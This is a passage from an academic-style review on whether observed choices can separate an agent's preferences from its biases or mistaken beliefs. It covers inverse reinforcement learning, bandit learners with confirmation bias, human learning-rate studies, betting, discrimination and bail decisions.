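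Two reward functions can lead to the same behaviour in one place and different behaviour elsewhere. Amin and Singh (2016) give the example, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, of an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y, which lies on the way, also gives a smaller reward. If the observer moves the walls, the agent's new route can show whether it values y. It can also put a lower bound on that value. If x is 11 steps away and y only 4, and the agent discounts each later step by a factor of 0.8 but still settles at y, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 0.21, times as much as x.

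Amin and Singh call this ambiguity experimental unidentifiability. They distinguish it from representational unidentifiability, which covers the choice of units and zero point and the fact that any behavior is consistent with having no preferences. They prove that an observer who can build any environment and see the agent's full policy in each one can remove experimental unidentifiability completely.

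Their observer first looks for the best state. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one state of each pair or move to the other. One environment can hold all the pairs, so each environment halves the number of candidates. The observer finds the worst state in the same way. For every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state's reward lies 70% of the way from worst to best.

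The observer can search for all these indifference points at once, halving the uncertainty each time, so the number of environments grows only in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the precision. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, 21 environments are enough, seven for each of the three searches.

Real experimenters can't build arbitrary environments, so Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only put up walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the best of the standard methods they tried was wrong by more than 5 on its worst square. After 25 random mazes the error was 0.97, nearly as large as the smaller rewards. When the observer chose each new maze to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the error after 25 mazes was 0.27.

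Later work relaxes some of these conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets the observer choose the environments. It cites results showing that an observer can recover a noisily optimal agent's reward up to a constant if the environments are varied enough and the observer knows the agent's policy in each. A review, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cites a proof that a reward inferred from sufficiently different environments can work in new ones even when the original environments don't fully determine it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the ambiguity remains if the human and the observer stay in one environment, even when the human actively helps.

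Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. An agent that always overrates square y by 0.2 will act in every maze as if y were worth 0.2 more, and their method will recover that inflated value very precisely. Observing the agent in new environments therefore doesn't distinguish an error it makes everywhere from a real preference for y.

Changing the environment can expose a mistake about one particular place. In the earlier grid example, a person sends a robot to the left edge because they think it will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. If the observer removes the treasure, that person no longer has a reason to choose the left edge, but someone who likes the left edge still does.

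Armstrong and Mindermann respond directly to Amin and Singh by describing a further kind of unidentifiability, which arises when the agent may be irrational. It can persist however many tasks the observer watches. In the extreme case, an agent whose rewards are the opposite of a rational agent's, and which always does what is worst by those rewards, behaves exactly like the rational agent in every environment.

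### An agent that discounts bad news

Changing outcomes doesn't separate a fixed misreading from a taste either, because both agents respond to the change the same way. It can separate them when the misreading depends on what the agent believes. The standard example is confirmation bias, which psychologists have documented in people.

Biechy and colleagues define it for a learner that uses Thompson sampling and updates correctly on whatever it records. Let m be the success rate that the agent expects from the arm it is playing. The definition has two conditions:

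- If the outcome r is below m, the agent records on average at least r + γ(m − r), where γ is above 0 and at most 1. Disappointing outcomes therefore move towards what it expected.
- The agent records every success correctly, but it records a failure as a failure with probability at most C(1 − m)^p, where C is positive and p is greater than 1. The more confident it is, the fewer failures get through.

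Their simulations use the weakest distortion that meets both conditions. With γ = 0.5, C = 1 and p = 2, the agent misreads 36% of failures if it expects a success rate of 0.2, 75% if it expects 0.5, and 99% if it expects 0.9.

### How the agent gets trapped

Biechy and colleagues prove that such an agent can play an inferior arm forever with positive probability. Their proof follows an agent that has recorded a success on each of its n plays of arm k. If its prior for this arm counted as α successes and β failures, it now expects a success rate of (α + n)/(α + β + n). The streak can end in two ways in the next round.

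First, the agent may register a failure. If the arm's true success rate is μ, the probability of this is at most

fₙ = (1 − μ) · C · (β/(α + β + n))^p,

which shrinks like 1/n^p.

Second, the agent may draw a higher success rate for another arm and switch to it. As n grows, the agent's draws for arm k get closer to 1, typically within about β/n. If the prior for another arm j counts as βⱼ failures, the probability that its draw exceeds x is at most a constant times (1 − x)^βⱼ. The probability eₙ that the agent leaves arm k therefore shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^b, where b is the smallest βⱼ among the other arms.

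The probability that the streak never ends is the product of all the factors (1 − eₙ)(1 − fₙ). Every factor is below 1, but the product can stay above zero if eₙ and fₙ shrink fast enough. If an agent leaves with probability 1/n in each round from n = 2 to N, it stays throughout with probability 1/N, which tends to zero as N grows. If it leaves with probability 1/n², it stays with probability (N + 1)/(2N), which never falls below one half. In general, the product is positive if eₙ and fₙ each have a finite sum over all rounds. The sum of fₙ is finite because p is greater than 1, and the sum of eₙ is finite if every rival's βⱼ is greater than 1.

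The condition on βⱼ means that the agent initially doubts that any rival has a success rate near 1. With a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, βⱼ is exactly 1, the chance of leaving at each step shrinks only like 1/n, and the agent eventually tries a rival with probability 1.

We can calculate this for one of the paper's simulations, in which four arms succeed at rates of 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The agent's prior counts as two successes and one failure for the first arm, and as one success and three failures for each of the others. While the agent stays on the first arm, it registers a failure with probability 0.056 in the first round and 0.003 in the eleventh. The probability that it never registers one is about 0.82, and the probability that it never draws a higher rate for another arm is about 0.53, so the probability that the streak never ends is 0.43. An agent on an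 endless streak loses 0.3 per round compared with the best arm, so the average loss across all agents is at least 0.13 per round forever.

The simulated agents lost more than that, about 0.3 per round, because some got trapped on other inferior arms. By T = 1,000, the biased agent had 17 times the regret of an unbiased one with the same priors. Biechy and colleagues tracked individual agents' beliefs in 4,000 runs, and 1,824 of the agents locked onto an arm with a true success rate of 0.5 and became almost certain that it always succeeded.

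In a second simulation, with two arms at 0.3 and 0.7, the predicted probability of lock-in was 0.790 for a rival prior that counted as five failures. The observed frequency over 20,000 runs was 0.787 ± 0.006. This close match confirms the calculation but isn't evidence about people.

Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer can identify confirmation bias from choices alone. Their equivalence proof for the static channel doesn't extend to this bias, because no fixed success rate reproduces a record that improves as the agent grows more confident. The choices might therefore show some trace of the bias.

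Any such trace must be faint once an agent is trapped. In the four-arm example, an unbiased agent in a world where the first arm never fails would play that arm forever with probability 0.53. The confirming agent does so with probability at least 0.43. An agent's never leaving the first arm is therefore evidence for the unbiased explanation by a factor of at most about 1.2.

### Testing with forced failures

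An observer who can make an arm fail can tell the two apart much better than one who only watches. In the test that Biechy and colleagues propose, the observer picks an arm the agent already rates highly and makes the agent play it for m rounds, with the reward set to zero each time. The agent then chooses freely. An unbiased learner abandons the arm after seeing m failures, but a confirming learner stays because it has recorded those failures as successes.

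In the main simulation, the agent starts with a belief about the tested arm equivalent to having seen five successes and one failure, so it expects a success rate of 0.83. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased learner expects 5/22, or 0.23, which is less than it expects from either rival arm. A confirming learner that misreads all 16 as successes expects 21/22, or 0.95, so the test has made it more confident in the arm.

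In a gentler version, the agent makes its own choices and the observer only makes the arm fail when the agent picks it. An unbiased learner soon stops picking the arm, while a learner with confirmation bias keeps picking it. The table shows when the total variation distance between the two types reached each target over 20,000 runs. At a distance of 0.9, an observer who starts from even odds can correctly identify the type of 95% of agents.

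| Distance to reach | Who picks the arm | Rounds needed | Failures an unbiased user suffers | Guaranteed bound on rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Observer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 105 |
| 0.5 | Agent | 6.4 | 4.8 | None given |
| 0.8 | Observer | 11.2 | 11.2 | 180 |
| 0.8 | Agent | 16.6 | 8.1 | None given |
| 0.9 | Observer | 16.1 | 16.1 | 260 |
| 0.9 | Agent | 27.0 | 9.6 | None given |

The guaranteed bounds are so much larger because the theorem adds up the worst cases for five ways the test can go wrong. The gentler version spares unbiased users about 40% of the failures, mostly because they leave early. A confirming user keeps picking the arm and so experiences nearly all 27 failures.

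These results are for an extreme bias. The simulation sets C to 0.01 and p to 2, so at the start the agent registers fewer than one in 3,000 forced failures. With C = 3, the gentler version takes 34 rounds. With C = 4, it doesn't reach 0.9 within 600 rounds, although the version with forced choices still takes only 24. If p is still 2, an agent with C = 4 misreads eight out of nine failures at the start. That is still a severe bias, but enough of these agents notice a failure and leave that the gentler test can't reliably separate them from unbiased ones.

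### What the test can't separate

Forced failures can't distinguish an agent with a static channel and v = 0 from its unbiased twin. The biased agent overlooks some of its successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. Suppose it notices 75% of successes. It then records successes at a rate of 0.45 on an arm whose true rate is 0.60. Its unbiased twin faces an arm that really succeeds 45% of the time. When the observer forces a failure, both agents record a failure. In all other rounds, both record a success with probability 0.45. Their records and choices therefore have the same distribution at every step, whatever schedule of forced failures the observer follows.

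Forcing successes would distinguish the two agents, because the unbiased agent would record all of them and the biased agent would record only 75%. Biechy and colleagues consider only forced failures.

If v is above 0, the biased agent reads some forced failures as successes and its twin reads none, so the two are no longer equivalent. Biechy and colleagues also leave open how well an observer could separate them and which interventions would do it best. A small v doesn't help much. With v = 0.15, the agent reads only 2.4 of 16 forced failures as successes on average. Starting from the same belief as before, it then expects 0.34 from the arm instead of 0.23. Both agents would usually choose one of the rivals next, so the observer would learn little from a single choice.

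The test can also mistake a preference for a bias, which matters more for telling the two apart. Biechy and colleagues compare the confirming agent with an unbiased agent that wants only successes. But an unbiased agent might read every outcome correctly and still enjoy playing the tested arm even when it loses, say on 70% of those occasions. After 16 forced failures, it would have enjoyed about 11 of the plays, and a rough calculation suggests it would still choose the arm about nine times in ten. An observer who follows the rule "whoever stays is biased" would misclassify most agents of this kind.

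A second test on a different arm could help. After failures, the confirming agent should be slow to abandon any arm it is confident about, whereas an agent with a taste for one arm should abandon the others at the normal rate. This works only if the agent is confident about a second arm and doesn't also like that arm for its own sake.

### A language model as observer and as user

The small language model Qwen3-4B did no better than chance at telling biased agents from unbiased ones when it saw only their choices. Biechy and colleagues also gave it logs from confirming and unbiased agents that showed when the observer had forced a failure. They scored its stated confidence by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random biased agent a higher score than a random unbiased one. The AUROC peaked at 0.92 when the observer forced the choices and at 0.77 when the agent chose freely.

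The model's yes-or-no answers were much worse: their accuracy levelled off at 0.68 and 0.55 respectively. The model often ranked users correctly but set the cut-off between them in the wrong place. A better cut-off might fix much of this, though finding it would require users of known type. A stronger model might also do better with these logs.

In another trial, the model played the user. The experimenters gave it a track record for an option, or told it how confident to be, then showed it an outcome and asked whether the option had succeeded. It always reported successes correctly. When given a track record, it also reported some failures as successes, more often as its confidence rose, up to 35% at a confidence of 0.83.

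Biechy and colleagues see close agreement with their definition, but their fitted curve (γ = 0.15, C = 36, p = 1.17) doesn't support that very well. It predicts that the model misreports only 12% of failures at a confidence of 0.83. Across the range they tested, from 0.05 to 0.95, the condition that creates the trap has no effect on the curve, which is 0.15 times the confidence. An agent with that much distortion on an arm with a true rate of 0.5 would come to expect about 0.54, so it would be slightly too optimistic but not trapped.

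Experiments that intervene on simulated users have another problem. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model playing a user fills in unstated details from the whole conversation, including the experimental treatment. In their example, two health coaches talk to the same simulated 30-year-old man. If one coach uses technical language, the model may start to play a serious athlete, and the experiment then compares two different men.

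Lin and colleagues suggest asking the simulated user about traits that the treatment couldn't have changed, such as race. If the answers differ between treatments, the user has drifted. The Qwen3-4B trial needs this kind of check because a long record of success might lead the model either to misread a failure or to play a different sort of person, one who doesn't admit to failures.

### From simulated agents to people

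The guarantees hold only if the user is one of the types that the observer considers. Biechy and colleagues list other possible explanations for a person's choices, including habits, attitudes to risk, strategic behaviour and changing goals. Somebody who stops choosing an arm after a dozen failures may have changed their belief about it, but they may also be tired, annoyed or suspicious of the experimenter. Biechy and colleagues call for randomised controls to separate these reactions from learning.

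Even under the model's assumptions, a test with 95% accuracy can be misleading when few users are biased. If one user in ten is biased and the test misclassifies 5% of biased users and 5% of unbiased users, about a third of the users it flags as biased will be unbiased.

Biechy and colleagues say that 16 failures in a row would frustrate people, make them lose trust or drive them away. They want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes, and propose tests only in low-stakes settings, with people who have consented and can verify the counter-evidence. These limits rule out most real uses of the test as they define it. An observer could still draw people's attention to failures that actually happened, but this would be slower for an arm that rarely fails, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Finding a bias also doesn't correct it or make the user better off.

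Biechy and colleagues suggest that if many people face the same unknown arms, an observer could infer the arms' rewards from their combined choices. Passive data might then be enough to classify most users, with interventions needed only for the unclear cases.

This could work for static channels because u − v is never greater than 1, so a channel can shrink or reverse the gap between two arms but never widen it. Suppose some users explore as if two arms differed by 0.10, and others as if they differed by 0.06. If they all use the same learning rule and care only about payoffs, the users with the smaller gap must be misreading something.

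This doesn't help if everyone has the same bias. It also fails if each user may face a different environment and the observer knows nothing about how environments vary. As Biechy and colleagues note, a population of biased users can then behave exactly like a population of unbiased users in other environments.

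## What have studies of people shown?

Psychologists who run bandit tasks often report that people learn more from good news about their own choices than from bad news. They infer this by fitting a learning model to people's choices, but the usual model gives the same result for several other kinds of learner.

In that model, a person keeps an estimate Q of each arm's reward and, after an outcome r, moves it part of the way towards r:

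Q ← Q + α(r − Q).

The fraction α is the learning rate. To look for bias, researchers fit one rate for outcomes that are better than expected and another for outcomes that are worse. Positivity bias means that the rate for the chosen arm is higher after pleasant surprises. In some experiments people also see what the other arm would have paid. Confirmation bias then means that they also learn more from the other arm's disappointments than from its successes. (This is simpler than the earlier formal model, in which misperception grows with confidence.)

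A bias like this causes a lasting error. If α is 0.3 after a success and 0.1 after a failure, the estimate for an arm that succeeds half the time averages 0.75. Someone with that estimate would turn down a better arm, and so would someone who simply liked the one they had.

### An ideal learner that looks biased

In *Bias or Optimality?*, Godara (2025) simulated an ideal Bayesian learner who sees the outcomes of both arms, then fitted the usual model to its choices. The fitted learning rates showed both positivity bias and confirmation bias, although the learner had neither.

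This happens because a Bayesian's learning rate falls with experience. With a prior that treats all success rates as equally likely, the estimate after s successes in t outcomes is (s + 1)/(t + 2). Another success raises it to (s + 2)/(t + 3), which is 1/(t + 3) of the way from the old estimate to 1. A failure moves it the same fraction of the way to 0. The rate is therefore the same for good and bad news, but it falls from 0.33 at the first outcome to 0.04 at the twenty-fourth. The usual model cannot represent this fall because its rates are constant.

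A falling learning rate and a confirmation bias both make people switch arms less often. Suppose both arms succeed half the time. An unbiased learner with a constant rate of 0.3 typically has estimates of the two arms that differ by about 0.3. Each outcome moves an estimate by about 0.15, so one round can wipe out the difference. After 24 rounds, a Bayesian's estimates typically differ by only 0.13, but each new outcome moves them by less than 0.02, so the Bayesian rarely switches. A constant-rate model can match such steady choices only if something keeps its estimates far apart, as confirmation bias does.

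Godara then fitted four models to human choices from an experiment that Palminteri and colleagues published in 2017. The table gives the average misfit (the negative log-likelihood) and the average BIC, which doubles the misfit and adds a penalty for each free parameter. Lower is better for both.

| Model | Free parameters | Misfit | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 9.48 | 22.13 |
| Constant rate, no bias | 2 | 9.12 | 24.59 |
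| Constant rates with confirmation bias | 3 | 6.89 | 23.31 |
| Four separate constant rates | 5 | 6.14 | 28.17 |

The Bayesian model has the best BIC for more participants than any other model, but the model with four separate rates fits best if we ignore BIC's penalty for extra parameters. Godara doesn't conclude that people are Bayesian and suspects that a mixture of bias and falling rates may describe them better.

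That caution seems right, because the ranking depends heavily on the penalty. The scores imply a penalty of about 3.2 per parameter, the value for a fit to 24 choices. If one set of parameters were fitted to several blocks of 24 choices, the biased model's closer fit could matter much more, since the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the number of choices. The average BIC scores of the Bayesian and confirmation-bias models also differ by only 1.2, while the scores vary between people with a standard deviation of more than 10.

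*Learning From Success or Failure?* reports a similar result for the Iowa Gambling Task, in which people draw cards from four decks. A model with constant learning rates showed a positivity bias, even after the researchers controlled for a tendency to repeat choices. The bias disappeared when they let the rates change over time. But the constant-rate model fitted 55 participants better and the time-varying model fitted 54 better, so the choices didn't favour either explanation.

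Godara proposes a test that uses people's estimates of the arms' success rates. After the main task, the experimenter trains people separately on a new arm, then lets them choose between it and an old one. Suppose the old arm succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 60%. A Bayesian who saw typical outcomes would choose the new arm. The biased learner who estimates the old arm's success rate at 75% would usually choose the old arm. An unbiased person who likes the old arm or distrusts the new one would do the same, so the experimenter would still need to control for these preferences.

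### Repeating choices out of habit

People also tend to repeat a choice whatever it paid, which psychologists call perseveration. The standard way to model this adds a choice trace C for each arm, which rises towards 1 when the person picks the arm and decays towards 0 when they don't. The probability of choosing A over B then depends on

β(Q_A − Q_B) + φ(C_A − C_B),

where β measures how strongly the estimates guide the choice and φ measures how strongly past choices do. If β is 5 and φ is 1.5, an arm that somebody has always picked gets the same advantage over one they have never picked as an extra 0.3 of reward would give it. We can call this a habit or a growing fondness for the familiar, and the formula is the same for both.

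Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, show that a learning bias and a habit of repeating choices can be mistaken for each other. They simulated learners who had the habit but no bias, and these learners appeared biased when fitted with a model that had no choice trace. Simulated learners with a bias but no habit appeared habitual when the model lacked separate learning rates. A hybrid model with both features correctly distinguished the two tendencies in their simulations.

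They then ran a web experiment with 143 people. Fits of the model without a choice trace showed a clear positivity bias when people saw only the outcome of the arm they chose, and a clear confirmation bias when they saw both outcomes. In the hybrid model, neither bias was significant (p = 0.59 and p = 0.36). This held only when the trace covered several past choices; some bias remained when it covered only the latest one. Fits of the hybrid model to two older datasets confirmed a learning bias in only one.

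In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) argue that the hybrid model doesn't fully solve the problem. They took ten published bandit experiments and fitted a model with a habit but no learning bias to each participant's choices. They used the fitted values to simulate 1,001 new sets of choices per participant, then fitted the hybrid model to those. The fits showed a learning bias in nearly every experiment, although the simulated participants had none.

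The fitting method is part of the cause. Researchers usually combine the data with a prior on each parameter, and the usual prior on φ pulls it towards zero. The fitted habit is then too weak, and a learning bias accounts for the rest of the repetition. Fitting without priors reduced the false bias but didn't remove it, because the estimates are still skewed when data are scarce. In simulations of one common design, the false bias took about 7,000 trials to disappear, while most of the ten experiments used a few hundred per person.

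Vidal-Perez and colleagues therefore compare the bias in the real data with the false bias that habit alone would produce. They measure bias both as the difference between the learning rates for confirming and disconfirming outcomes and as that difference divided by the sum of the two rates.

| Measure of bias | Experiments with a significant bias, usual hybrid method | Experiments with a significant bias, new test |
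|---|---|---|
| Difference between rates | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Difference divided by sum | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

Only three of the ten experiments pass the new test on both measures. Across all ten, the bias is still significant (p < 0.001), and the rates differ by about 0.1 on average.

This is good evidence that habit alone doesn't explain people's choices, but it doesn't answer Godara's objection. The simulated people in the comparison have constant learning rates, so an unbiased person whose rate falls with experience could also differ from them. One of the three experiments that pass on both measures is the one Godara reanalysed. Vidal-Perez and colleagues themselves list falling learning rates among the other processes that could make people repeat choices.

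### Designs that separate habit from biased learning

They also propose an experiment in which habit and biased learning predict different choices. It has four arms with normally distributed rewards, two with a mean of 2 and two with a mean of 1. In each pair, one arm has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 0.5. People first choose many times between a good arm and a bad one, and see both outcomes. They then choose between the two good arms and between the two bad ones, without seeing the results.

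People mostly pick the good arms in the first phase, so someone with confirmation bias gives too much weight to the best outcomes of the good arms and the worst outcomes of the bad arms. Both errors are larger for the more variable arm. If confirming outcomes count three times as much as others, the estimates settle at around 2.44 for the more variable good arm and 2.22 for the other good arm, and at around 0.56 for the more variable bad arm and 0.78 for the other bad arm. This person should choose the more variable good arm and the less variable bad arm. Someone who enjoys risk should choose the more variable arm both times. Someone with a habit has no reason to prefer either arm in a pair, because they picked both about equally often.

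The design should also work against Godara's alternative, because a learner who treats good and bad news alike estimates the means correctly on average, whether or not the learning rate falls. But it can't rule out every preference. Someone might actually feel pleasant surprises from their own picks three times as strongly as unpleasant ones, feel relief when the other arm does badly, and learn accurately from those feelings. They would make the same choices as a biased learner. An ordinary reward function excludes such a person because their enjoyment depends on what they expected, but it isn't strange for people to feel this way.

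A reviewer of *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, by the same researchers (Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran), suggested another way to separate habit from biased learning. In the experiment, people played a bandit task in which the sources of feedback sometimes lied, at rates the players knew. People seemed to learn more from positive feedback, but the reviewer pointed out that habit produces a similar pattern. The reviewer proposed sometimes giving feedback when nobody had made a choice. Habit could not then explain any extra learning from positive feedback, because there would be no choice to repeat.

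Even a real learning bias need not harm the learner. Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, simulated populations of learners in which the least accurate 5% left no descendants. Positivity bias spread in every run in most of the stable environments. The exception was a rich environment, with success rates of 45% and 95%, where the opposite bias prevailed in 64% of runs. All these learners had constant learning rates, and Godara suggests this may be why such studies find an advantage in bias, since the bias gives a constant-rate learner some of the steadiness that a Bayesian learner gets from a falling rate.

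### Pessimism about untried arms

An agent that expects too little from an arm may never try it, and so look as if it dislikes the arm. Guo and Yu (2018), in *Why so gloomy?*, looked for such pessimism in 107 students, who each played 200 games with four arms and 15 choices per game. The arms were fishing holes on four lakes. The average success rate was 0.67 on two lakes and 0.33 on the other two. Within each pair, the holes varied more on one lake than on the other.

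A biased prior is usually hard to identify because nobody knows what evidence the person had, but this experiment supplied the evidence. Before each lake, the students learned whether fish were abundant and saw a report of catches from ten attempts at each of 20 places. Those 200 attempts are enough to estimate the lake's average to within about 0.05. The game gives no evidence about holes the player never tries, so the right estimate for those holes is the lake's average.

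Guo and Yu asked 32 of the students for these estimates at the end of each game. The estimates were significantly too low on three of the four lakes and didn't differ significantly between rich and poor lakes, so the students underestimated the rich lakes most.

The priors inferred from people's choices alone depend on the assumed learning model. If we assume people believe each hole's success rate is fixed, as it was, the priors that best fit their choices follow the true averages closely (a correlation of 0.96). If we assume people believe a hole's rate can suddenly change, the fitted priors are about the same on every lake, as the reported estimates were. So the same choices can come from people who believed the fishing reports and thought the rates were fixed, or from people who expected poor fishing on every lake and thought the rates could change.

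Guo and Yu prefer the model with changing rates because it matches what people said and predicts their choices better. On average, it gave the hole a person picked a probability of 0.42, compared with 0.39 for the model with fixed rates and 0.25 for guessing. The fitted values imply that people expected a hole's rate to change about once every three or four choices.

In their reports, people may have talked down the holes they passed over, or they may have passed them over because they already had a low opinion of them. Guo and Yu argue that neither effect explains why the underestimate was larger on the rich lakes. But people who gave much the same number every time, without much thought, would also underestimate the rich lakes most. With reports from only 32 people, the study could also have missed a modest difference between lakes (p = 0.09 for rich against poor).

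The pessimism may also have been useful. In simulations, learners who expected change and chose with some randomness earned more if their prior was too low, probably because low expectations of the other holes kept them from leaving a good one. But the students' priors weren't low enough to earn the most, so Guo and Yu suggest that these priors were a compromise between earning well and describing the lakes correctly.

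### Risk preferences in people who are still learning

Experimenters often measure attitudes to risk by offering a sure reward and a gamble with the same average payoff. If a subject keeps taking the sure reward, they call the subject risk-averse. Field and Bonsall (2020), in *Experimental subjects do not know what we think they know*, point out that this label assumes the subject knows the averages are the same. A subject who has to learn the payoffs from a limited number of trials will rarely believe that they are.

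Field and Bonsall's example is an experiment on yellow-eyed juncos, a kind of bird. Each bird got 16 forced trials in which to learn the options before it could choose. Suppose the sure option gives 3 seeds and the gamble gives 2 or 4 with equal probability. Field and Bonsall model a bird that starts with a uniform prior over the sure option's chance of giving 3 seeds and over the gamble's chance of giving 4. After the sure option has given 3 seeds 16 times out of 16, the bird puts the chance of another 3 at only 17/18, so it expects 2.83 seeds. After the gamble has given 4 seeds eight times and 2 seeds eight times, it expects exactly 3. A bird that cares only about the average number of seeds would choose the gamble and look as if it enjoyed risk.

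This calculation is about an imagined learner and doesn't show that real juncos chose for this reason. It also depends on the bird thinking that the sure option might give nothing. Field and Bonsall add that the problem may matter less in studies of people, because experimenters can tell participants the probabilities. In a bandit task, however, experimenters deliberately withhold the probabilities.

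Learning can also make an agent look risk-averse. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* simulates learners who choose between a sure reward of 1 and a risky option whose payoffs have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1. About 31% of the risky payoffs are below 1. Depending on how they learn and explore, the simulated learners can come to avoid the risky option. Researchers call this the hot stove effect. A learner who has bad luck early stops choosing the risky option and so never finds out that it is better on average. An observer who knows the true means but not the learner's history could easily mistake this for a dislike of risk.

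Asking people what they expect helps to separate mistaken beliefs from preferences. In *The Experience-Experience Gap* (Rosenberg and Eldar, 2025), participants experienced different distributions of outcomes, estimated each one and said which they preferred. In a task that made the whole distribution easy to learn, people's preferences differed from their own estimates, so wrong estimates can't fully explain those preferences. The difference disappeared in a task that made the distribution hard to learn.

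When people's choices differ from what their own estimates imply, the cause isn't necessarily a taste for risk, though. Rosenberg and Eldar find that the difference fits prospect theory, a standard account of risky choice in which people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and misweight some probabilities. Misweighting can have the same effect on a choice as a taste for large wins. Researchers have studied this ambiguity most closely in racetrack betting.

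### Racetrack bets

Bettors lose more per dollar on long shots than on favourites. They may bet on long shots because they enjoy the chance of a big win, or because they overestimate how often long shots win. *Explaining the Favorite–Long Shot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) shows that either explanation can fit the odds on single horses perfectly. The paper separates the two with compound bets such as the exacta, in which the bettor has to name the first two horses in order.

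Suppose one $1 bet returns $4 with probability 0.2, and another returns $14 with probability 0.04. A bettor who reads the probabilities correctly accepts both if they value a $4 return at 5 units and a $14 return at 25, since each bet is then worth 1 unit on average. A bettor who values only the money accepts both if they misread 0.2 as 1/4 and 0.04 as 1/14. Now take an exacta in which the first horse wins with probability 0.2 and, if it does, the second horse comes next with probability 0.2, so the exacta pays off with probability 0.04.

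| How the bettor judges the exacta | Perceived probability | Return needed on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 0.04 correctly and loves big wins | 0.04 | $14 |
| Misreads each step as 1/4, then multiplies | 1/16 | $16 |
| Multiplies first, then misreads 0.04 as 1/14 | 1/14 | $14 |

Snowberg and Wolfers used data on 6.4 million starts in American horse races from 1992 to 2001. They fitted both explanations to the odds on single horses, then used each to predict the prices of compound bets. The predictions that assumed misperception at each step were closer to the actual prices, so Snowberg and Wolfers conclude that misperception drives the bias.

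The test can't show that misperception in general explains the bets better than love of risk does. As the last row shows, someone who multiplies the chances first and then misreads the result makes the same bets as someone who loves big wins. The evidence fits people who misread each step separately better than it fits either of these. The analysis also treats the betting public as one typical bettor, though people who buy exactas may have different tastes from those who bet on a single horse.

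### Distaste or a mistaken belief about a group

Suppose an employer offers $20 an hour to workers from one group and $18 to equally productive workers from another. The employer may dislike the second group enough to want $2 an hour for putting up with them, or may wrongly believe that they produce $2 an hour less. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, show that researchers who assume employers' beliefs are accurate will mistake the false belief for dislike, because they see that the groups are equally productive and conclude that beliefs can't explain the pay gap.

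They consider three remedies: asking evaluators what they believe, giving them accurate information about the groups, and varying how much they know about each individual. The third works for the same reason that watching a bandit learner explore does. Evidence about a worker gradually corrects a mistaken belief but doesn't change a distaste.

In *The Dynamics of Discrimination*, Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019) tested how discrimination changes with a person's record. They posted on a large online platform where users evaluate each other's contributions, and varied the apparent gender and past evaluations of the accounts. Women with no record got worse evaluations than men, but after a series of good evaluations, women did better than men.

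A fixed distaste for women can't produce this reversal, and simple learning about quality would only shrink the gap. But if evaluators think that others hold women to a higher standard, they will find a good record more impressive from a woman than from a man. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg show that, in their model, the reversal implies that some evaluators have biased beliefs. However, the distaste may depend on status, since somebody could resent female newcomers and enjoy supporting women who have proved themselves. To rule this out, Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg assume that a good record changes what people believe about a woman's work but not how much they like rewarding her.

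### Judges who decide on bail

A judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict whether that person will return to court. If the judge detains many people who seem low-risk, the judge may be overestimating their risk or may care more about the harm they could do. By the belief–utility identity, a suitable change in what the judge cares about can lead to the same decisions as a mistaken prediction.

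Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, addresses this problem with an exclusion restriction, the assumption that certain characteristics of a defendant may affect the judge's prediction but not how much the judge minds each kind of error. The judge must then apply the same risk cut-off to defendants who are alike in every other recorded respect, so a judge who predicts accurately will release those below it and detain those above it.

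For example, suppose age is the excluded characteristic. Among otherwise similar defendants, the younger ones a judge releases miss court 30% of the time, while the older ones the judge detains would have missed it at most 15% of the time. If the judge predicts risk accurately, the cut-off must be at least 30% to explain the releases and at most 15% to explain the detentions. No cut-off can meet both conditions, so the judge must be making prediction mistakes.

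Nobody observes whether a detained defendant would have returned to court. Rambachan estimates limits on how many would have failed to return, using the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. More lenient judges release some of the people whom a stricter judge would detain, and how those people behave after release shows how risky such defendants can be on average. Using data from New York City, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes.

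That figure can be trusted only if the exclusion restriction holds. In the example, a judge might think it worse to jail a 19-year-old than a 40-year-old who is equally likely to miss court. The judge could then apply a cut-off of 35% to the young and 10% to the old while predicting the risk accurately for both groups. The data on who came back to court can't show whether the judge has this preference. A critic who thinks judges may care about age for its own sake would have to exclude a different characteristic, and if judges may care about every recorded characteristic, the test can't detect any mistakes.

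## Can enough behaviour, or a preference for simple explanations, settle the question?

Rambachan could detect judges' mistakes only by assuming that some characteristics of a defendant don't affect what a judge cares about. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that nobody can avoid such an assumption, because even an observer who knows what a person would do in every situation and prefers simple explanations can't tell what the person wants.

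Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the person's complete policy, meaning the action the person would take in each possible situation. More watching would add nothing, because the observer can already predict every action. No real observer knows that much. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the harder case of an AI system whose behaviour only partly reveals its model of the world, and which actions it might take when the environment changes.

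### Any reward fits any behaviour

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann's one-line proof that any reward function can be made compatible with any policy π uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π.

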